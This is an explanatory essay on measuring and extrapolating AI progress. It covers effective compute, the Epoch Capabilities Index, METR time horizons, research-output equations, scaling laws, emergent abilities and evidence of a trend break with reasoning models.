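# Are the returns to AI research steady enough to extrapolate?

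## What are the returns to AI research, and how are they measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of making AI systems more capable, or making equally capable ones cheaper. The research inputs are researchers' labour, data and computing power ("compute"). Some of the compute is used for experiments and the rest for training, the long calculation in which a model learns from data. The returns to AI research are the amount of improvement that a given increase in research inputs produces.

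Inputs and performance have risen together for more than a decade, and plots of test results against the date often look like straight lines, which forecasters extend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates its trend to suggest that within five years, AI systems could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Whether such a forecast is credible depends on what has kept the line straight so far.

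People often conflate the claim that performance rises by a steady amount each year with the claim that a given increase in inputs produces a predictable improvement. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points to some score, and that spending rises tenfold every two years. The score then rises five points a year, and both claims hold. If spending levels off, a tenfold increase would still add ten points, but the score would stop rising. If instead a tenfold increase began to add only five points just as spending began to rise tenfold every year, the score would still rise five points a year, even though the returns had halved. The yearly gain is the growth of inputs multiplied by the returns on them, so we can't separate the two from the yearly gain alone.

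### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A laboratory can improve its models by training them with more compute or by finding better algorithms and data, which researchers group together as software. Comparing the two requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses training compute. It defines a method's "compute-equivalent gain" as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement from that method. The calculation starts with the scores of two models that have the same training compute C, one trained as efficiently as possible without the new method and one that uses it. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old approach would need to reach the second model's higher score.

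Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the combined gain from better methods so far. For example, a laboratory might train a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it buys 400 units, and its researchers have found methods with a combined gain of 3. Its effective compute is now 1,200 units, so the new model should do about as well as one trained with last year's methods on 1,200 units. Spending contributed a factor of four and software a factor of three. After a second year like the first, the laboratory has 1,600 units of compute, a combined gain of 9, and 14,400 units of effective compute.

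The multiplication assumes that a better method gives the same gain at every scale. An essay in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI draws capability as a line that rises with training compute, and a better method as a shift of the whole line to the left by the same factor. But Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to reason step by step, typically helps bigger models more. A method whose advantage over the older one grows with compute is called a scale-dependent innovation. It has no single gain to multiply by, and measuring it on small models will understate how much it helps large ones.

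Gains also differ widely between tasks. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned on examples of people following instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language benchmarks. Some gains also depend on a larger model that already exists. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. This counts as a gain of thirty or more, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation does not let a laboratory reach beyond the best model it already has. Effective compute is useful for estimating orders of magnitude, but it is probably not accurate to two significant figures.

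### Two measures of ability

Effective compute describes what went into a model. For what came out, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and any single benchmark has a short life. Early models all score near zero on it, and a few years later (sometimes a few months) every new model scores near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing many benchmarks and many models on one scale, which Epoch AI now publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The formula at its core is:

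expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that differs from benchmark to benchmark. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. A computer fits C, D and α jointly to a large table of known scores. Models scored on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

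Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in ability therefore looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks, which should reduce the effect of any one benchmark's slope.

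The ECI is fitted without release dates or compute, so any steady rise in ability over time is not built into the method. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 stood at 2.65 in the version of the scale that Ho and colleagues first used. It would therefore be meaningless to call GPT-5 fifteen percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

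The time horizon starts from something more tangible. Kwa, West and their colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, and for most of them timed skilled people doing the work. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted, for each model, a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β is a slope, unrelated to the β in the research equation below. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but difficulty is measured by the time people need instead of being inferred from the scores. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),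 so a model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80 percent horizon of half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) defines an AI's time horizon as the amount of human labour that it can replace with even odds of success. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes much sooner. The measurement also depends on which humans do the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own coding jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The supply of long tasks is another limitation. METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still warns that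 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### The research-output equation

Economists have a standard way of relating research effort to results, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study productivity in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the methods for fitting it to data and applied them to software. Let A stand for software efficiency, so that when A doubles, half the compute gives the same result. Let R stand for research effort. Then:

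growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The full version also has a constant multiplier, which shifts the level of A without changing its long-run growth rate. The exponent λ measures how progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is below one, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how accumulated knowledge affects further progress. If β is positive, each gain in efficiency makes the next percentage gain harder to get, which matches economists' finding that ideas are getting harder to find.

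Now let effort grow at a constant rate n, and look for a steady state, a condition in which A also grows at some constant rate g. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side has to be constant too. But R^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. The two cancel only if λn = βg, which gives:

g = (λ/β) × n = r × n

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns parameter. A sustained 1% increase in research effort eventually raises software efficiency by r percent. (Some writers instead define r using cumulative effort, so that doubling the effort accumulated to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The two definitions agree when effort grows exponentially, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as yearly effort.) If the growth rate of A departs from its steady-state value, rn, it tends to return. When A grows faster than rn, ideas get harder to find faster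 than new effort can offset, so growth slows. When A grows more slowly than rn, new effort more than offsets the increasing difficulty, so growth speeds up.

In an invented example, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is 0.5, and a laboratory quadruples its research effort every year. In the steady state, its software efficiency doubles every year, so after four years it has 16 times the original efficiency and puts in 256 times the original effort. Each doubling takes four times the effort of the one before. But efficiency follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and an observer who saw only that line might well conclude that research was as productive as ever. If the laboratory then froze its effort, efficiency would keep rising, but by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. After five more years, it would be about 4.5 times its level at the freeze, compared with 32 times on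 the old trend.

Diminishing returns thus produce smooth exponential growth in output when inputs grow exponentially. A steady trend is therefore not evidence that ideas have stopped getting harder to find, and it can continue as they get harder if research effort keeps growing at the same rate. The value of r also matters, especially if AI systems come to do the research themselves. In that case, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* identifies r = 1 as the dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that fades.

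A quick way to estimate r from the equation is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This works if both have been growing exponentially and if someone can measure them, but measuring them is hard. For a chess program, R might be the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and a faster-growing R means a lower r. If R is measured in money instead, twice the spending does not buy twice the research if salaries rise. And if compute for experiments has grown faster than the number of researchers, an estimate that counts only researchers will attribute to them progress that came from the extra compute, and r will come out too high.

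People and machines both do research, but r is a single number. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that either can perform, with the weakest tasks holding back the rest. In his model, the progress a dollar buys depends on which tasks machines can do and how severe the bottlenecks are, so there is no reason to expect r to stay constant while that division of labour changes.

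Research inputs can be too hard to measure even for old and well-documented technologies. Erdil and colleagues recount that Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who made the best-known estimates of research productivity, wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because so many kinds of research, from generators to LEDs, had contributed to it. More worryingly, Erdil and colleagues report that in practice, often no measure of inputs fits the record significantly better than setting λ to zero, which amounts to assuming that effort makes no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, and a likelier explanation is that two series that both rise smoothly contain little information about how one responds to the other. Of the two claims at the start of this section, then, the evidence that AI performance has risen steadily over time is direct, while the evidence on how much a given increase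 in effort improves performance is thin and depends on what one chooses to count.

### How the choice of scale bends the line

Output is also hard to measure, because the same progress can look like a straight line or a curve depending on the units. The table follows an imaginary series of models, released one a year, whose index rises by ten points each time. The benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1 in the ECI formula, and each ten-point rise in the index corresponds to a fourfold increase in time horizon.

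| Year | Ability index | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 12% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 135 | 27% | 1 hour |
| 3 | 145 | 50% | 4 hours |
| 4 | 155 | 73% | 16 hours |
| 5 | 165 | 88% | 64 hours |

Progress is perfectly steady when measured by the index. On the benchmark, it speeds up and then slows down, and by year five some people will write that AI has hit a wall. The time horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises steadily.

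Real measures are related in much this way. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their original scale explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with each unit of ability multiplying the horizon by about 40. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls the steady line of the ECI and the steeply rising curve of the time horizon "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". He also found that the raw share of METR's tasks that a model completes, plotted against time, looks very like the logarithm of its horizon, with every six percentage points worth about one doubling. He gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. That update added more minutes to the horizon than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings.

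The right scale for measuring AI progress is disputed. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob argues that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. FrontierMath consists of 300 problems, so a jump of 20 points means 60 newly solved problems, which may reflect a real leap in mathematical skill or one trick that solved 60 similar problems. She is less concerned about time horizons, because hours are a real quantity. Lewis is more doubtful about them. He suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case an exponential horizon may just be steady improvement expressed in hours. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* sees some circularity in choosing the logarithm of task length as the natural scale and then finding that progress on it is linear.

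Lewis seems right that no existing scale can settle whether AI is "really" accelerating, but a forecaster can often do without an answer. If the logarithm of the time horizon has followed a straight line for years, extending the line predicts next year's horizon in hours, and that prediction can be checked without agreeing on what capability is. The circularity is a more practical worry, because anyone free to choose the scale after seeing the data can turn any rising series into a straight line. Straightness counts as evidence only if the scale was fixed first and later models then fell on the line.

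The research-output equation has the same problem. Erdil and colleagues note that, for a given record X, it may be unclear whether A should be X, its logarithm or its exponential. They advise choosing the version they would expect to grow exponentially when inputs do. For the chess engine Stockfish, Epoch AI defined A as the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains in playing strength. That choice is sensible, but a different one would have changed the estimate of r.

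### Jumps and breaks

A trend can fail suddenly or gradually. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would predict, and expresses its size in years of progress at the past rate. It excludes the first appearance of an invention, because going from zero to one would count as infinitely many years of progress and happens once with every invention.

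Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising 5 points a year. One year later, a new model scores 140. At the previous rate, that 40-point gain would have taken eight years. It took one, so the discontinuity is seven years. After that, the index goes back to rising 5 points a year.

A trend break is a lasting change in slope, with or without a jump. Suppose developers release a model every six months, and each release used to add 2.5 points to the same index but now adds 5. Each release gains only an extra half a year on the old trend, so none would attract much attention. But after seven years the index is 35 points above the old trend, as far as the jump put it, and the gap is still growing. If a forecaster extends the old trend, the error stays fixed after a jump but grows every year after a break.

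Searches for sudden jumps in progress will mostly miss breaks in the growth rate. When growth appears to have sped up, researchers following AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally start a new trend at the third point, after which fast progress counts as normal. The size of a jump also depends on the curve assumed for earlier progress. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth had been hyperbolic.

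Years of progress are an odd unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial when it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and an AI system could astonish everyone who used it yet fall far short of that. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, ten years amounts to about seventeen doublings, so a new model would need a horizon roughly 140,000 times its predecessor's to qualify.

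## How smooth has measured AI progress been?

### Predicting a model's error

AI progress is easiest to predict when developers keep the training method fixed and only increase the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Its error, usually called the loss, is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

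Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict this loss from the model's size, its data and its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, who revised an earlier law from OpenAI, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted this formula:

loss = E + a/N^x + b/T^y

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and T is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even if the model and its data were infinite, because some text, such as the name a novelist gives a new character, can't be fully predicted. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little data. The fit gave E = 1.69, a = 406, b = 411, x = 0.34 and y = 0.28.

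DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that scale, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the irreducible error. Making the model and its data both ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81, or 0.12 above the irreducible error. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore removes about half of the remaining error that scale can remove, so the returns diminish steeply but predictably.

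The irreducible error, E, is hard to estimate precisely. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper's plots and put E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two versions predict losses only about 0.04 apart for a model like Chinchilla, but they diverge more for models far larger than today's. Under the second version, the loss of 1.81 in the example above is unreachable at any scale.

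OpenAI used a scaling law to predict the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, researchers trained a series of small models with the same methods, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They fitted a curve with an irreducible term to the models' losses on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after the full training run began, and without using any of its partial results, they extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

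That is an impressive extrapolation across four orders of magnitude, but it depended on the small models and the large one sharing a training method, which rarely holds for AI progress as a whole. A scaling law describes how much models improve with more compute when the training method stays the same. It can't predict when someone will find a better method or how much laboratories will spend next year.

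### From error to abilities

People usually want to know whether a model can do particular tasks, such as writing a working program or adding two numbers. A low loss doesn't show this, because loss is an average error over trillions of tokens. Very few of those tokens involve adding two numbers, so a model could learn arithmetic, or fail to, with almost no effect on the average.

OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The forecast was good for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. The GPT-4 technical report also describes a test of whether a model judges a gamble by its odds rather than by how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

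*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes many abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. It calls these abilities emergent. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If many important abilities appear this way, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting them.

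Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in measured ability often come from the way researchers score answers. For example, a test might require ten-symbol answers and count one as correct only if every symbol is right. A model that gets each symbol right half the time, independently, will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 70 percent accuracy per symbol, the score is only 3 percent. At 90 percent it is 35 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. Steady improvement per symbol therefore produces scores that stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, the sudden jump became a gradual rise. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection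 of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sudden leaps in measured AI performance, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted performance against loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when they were graded with continuous scores. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters to users, because a program that is 90 percent correct usually doesn't run and a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. Even where the choice of score completely explains a leap, a forecaster needs to have tracked the partial-credit score beforehand to know when the leap will come.

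*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. Some earlier researchers had reported that the relationship is a straight line after a suitable transformation. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to such a line only 39 percent of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend. This second result is more worrying, because it means that a line that worked in one laboratory may fail in another.

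Other papers give more reason to think that better methods could predict benchmark scores. Researchers usually forecast a score in two steps. They use compute to predict an intermediate quantity, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and then use that quantity to predict accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes fitting accuracy directly to training compute instead. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves can fit every task, because accuracy improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on some. The paper instead trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy on a task from its past accuracy. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for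 logistic scaling laws.

Whether an error of two or three points is small depends partly on how far the forecast extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a law to models trained with less compute and used it to predict how often a model trained with more would solve problems on a benchmark. The forecasts were useful if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. The loss forecast for GPT-4 relied on models with at most about a ten-thousandth of its compute.

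All of these laws also concern pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then tune the model, for example to follow instructions, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this later training can change benchmark scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. Gains made after pretraining can make a forecast too low, as happened with an early one reported by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million dollars had lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 percent. On the same curve, a billion-dollar model would reach only 80 percent, and a trillion-dollar one 90. By the time CSET published these figures, the record already exceeded them, because users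 had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

### A break in the trend

Plots of ability against date combine the effects of bigger training runs, better methods, later tuning and cleverer use. No theory implies that the combined trend should be smooth, but the first long series looked remarkably straight. Ho and colleagues found that the best available models had improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) on the original scale of what became the ECI. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

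The combined index follows a straighter line than the individual benchmarks in it. On benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, a model's ability on the index explained an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation comes from specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index would predict on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that tests recognising places from images. Laboratories seem to focus on different abilities, and averaging across benchmarks hides those differences.

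Although the ECI's units are arbitrary, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that a change in its slope does indicate faster or slower progress. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for such a change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures:

- the ECI, with data going back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon;
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from several benchmarks with a formula much like the ECI's;
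- a similar index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another consisted of two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. (Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer; OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024.) In the third, an algorithm determined whether and where to add one breakpoint. The other five curves bend upwards, each more strongly than the last, ending with a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

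A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit old data better, whether or not the trend really bends, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve using only models released up to June 2024 and measured how far it missed the models released over the following six months. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. They chose the curve with the smallest average error. To see how robust each result was, they dropped observations one at a time and checked whether another curve would then have the smallest error. They also repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, partly because a laboratory that releases models more often can appear to progress faster.

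Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best, and a single straight line did clearly worse. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump above the old line. They then improved two to three times as fast as other models had, so the data contain a trend break as well as a jump.

Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the break. Within the same few months, developers began using much more compute when models answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries a task and is rewarded for success), and taught models to write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, their effects can't be separated in the data. The data also can't show whether the returns to AI research rose. Laboratories had started spending heavily on reinforcement learning, which had previously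 used little compute, and a faster rise in inputs would also have made the line steeper.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark, with no outside tools, and laboratories have not concentrated on that setting in recent training. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works best. WeirdML is only weak evidence that the acceleration is confined to checkable work, because it is a single benchmark and has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

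The three positive results are also not fully independent. FrontierMath, for example, is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index, and all three measures rank many of the same models. Separating reasoning models from others also became an obvious way to divide the data only after reasoning models had succeeded. So while the test is good evidence that a break occurred, it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the break from the models of early 2024.

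The biggest problem for extrapolation is that several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the two lines. If progress moved once from a slow line to a fast one, next year's gain should resemble last year's, but if progress is accelerating continuously, next year's gain should be larger and the two forecasts will move further apart every year. About a year and a half of reasoning models was too little to tell which was happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have since advanced at about twice their earlier pace, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for that estimate.

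### How fast do time horizons double?

METR's own history of the time horizon tells a similar story in more familiar units. Its first estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. On that data METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, and it saw no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. In January 2026 it revised the task collection, more than doubling the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, and measured 14 of the models again. The doubling times changed as follows:

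| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Yearly growth on revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Reading down either column, the pace depends heavily on where the line begins. The seven-month figure is still correct as an average over the whole period, but it averages slow early years with fast recent ones, and a forecaster who extends it from today will fall behind if the recent pace holds. Reading across, the revision itself made recent progress look faster. METR's new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35 and 57 percent, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which tilts the line upwards. METR suggests that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 131-day figure has a confidence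 interval of 107 to 161 days, and even that interval understates the uncertainty about which tasks belong in the collection. (In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting, so published horizons for the same model differ a little from one date to another.)

Trends over short periods are especially unreliable because each period contains only a handful of record-setting models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress in 2025 was therefore about 50 percent faster than the long-run pace, but it did not include the very large jump some had expected. Laboratories had greatly increased their reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and there had been reasonable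 arguments that this would produce an eight-hour horizon by then. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was a little over two hours.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring task difficulty by the time people need. METR's method assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a slight improvement in a model can raise its time horizon a lot. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

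The best models crossed that region just as the trend appeared to steepen. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of under 4 minutes on the revised tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of an hour. But the flat region can't explain all of the steepening. Fithian found that outside this region the relationship is close to linear, as METR assumes, and horizons kept growing quickly there. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the same tasks. That is a doubling about every 113 days, well below 196 days, though the estimate uses only two models. The break is probably real but somewhat smaller than the 89-day figure suggests.

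Errors in the human task times affect the slope of the trend less than they affect the horizons of individual models. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons of individual models by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

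An error that multiplies all the human completion times by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length will change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data can't rule out, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would have finished sooner than typical workers, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and recent growth would look slower than it was.

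The more immediate problem is that few test tasks remain that the best models fail. Estimating a model's 50 percent horizon requires both tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so the measurement could hardly distinguish that model from one released a year later.

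The longest tasks are also the least well measured. In the revised collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. It added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, together with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence from METR's tests of public models, and the second half of its title refers to the growing difficulty of measurement. If growth in time horizons appears to speed up or slow down from 2026 on, a shortage of hard tasks will be one of the first explanations to check.

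### Rising tides and crashing waves

METR's tasks are mostly software jobs that a computer can grade, and models tend to succeed or fail at them outright. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average over hundreds of tasks can rise gradually while individual tasks switch from impossible to easy, so workers might experience the progress as abrupt.

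Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tested whether other kinds of work show the same pattern in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They distinguish two ways automation could proceed. In a crashing wave, AI succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some length and fails at nearly all longer ones, so a modest improvement suddenly brings a whole range of longer tasks within reach. In a rising tide, success depends only weakly on task length, and improvement raises the success rate a little for tasks of every length.

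The researchers began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks that a language model might shorten by at least 10 percent, and turned 6,648 of them into 12,078 concrete examples. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the relevant work graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 9, producing more than 60,000 evaluations. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

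Across all models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, just under 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Task length had little effect. Making a task ten times as long lowered the predicted chance of scoring at least 7 by 6.6 percentage points, from 60 to about 53 percent. When Mertens and colleagues applied their method to the data of Kwa and colleagues, the slope was four times as steep, so the same tenfold increase would lower a 60 percent chance to about 34 percent.

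The study also separates two sources of improvement that a plot against time combines. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine many short steps, which size alone does not provide. If so, the overall rise over time has depended on better training as well as bigger models.

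Progress was both gradual and fast. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks that take people from five minutes to 24 hours, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate was on course to halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 at the minimally sufficient standard. They treat this as a fast scenario because growth in compute may slow.

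The same progress looks much faster when expressed as a time horizon. The length of task that models could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than any of METR's estimates. This is mostly because success hardly depended on task length, so a small improvement in the success rate greatly increased the length of task that models could complete at a given rate. If the slope had been four times as steep, the same improvement in the odds of success would have produced a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. For the same reason, comparing doubling times between kinds of work can be misleading without also comparing the slopes.

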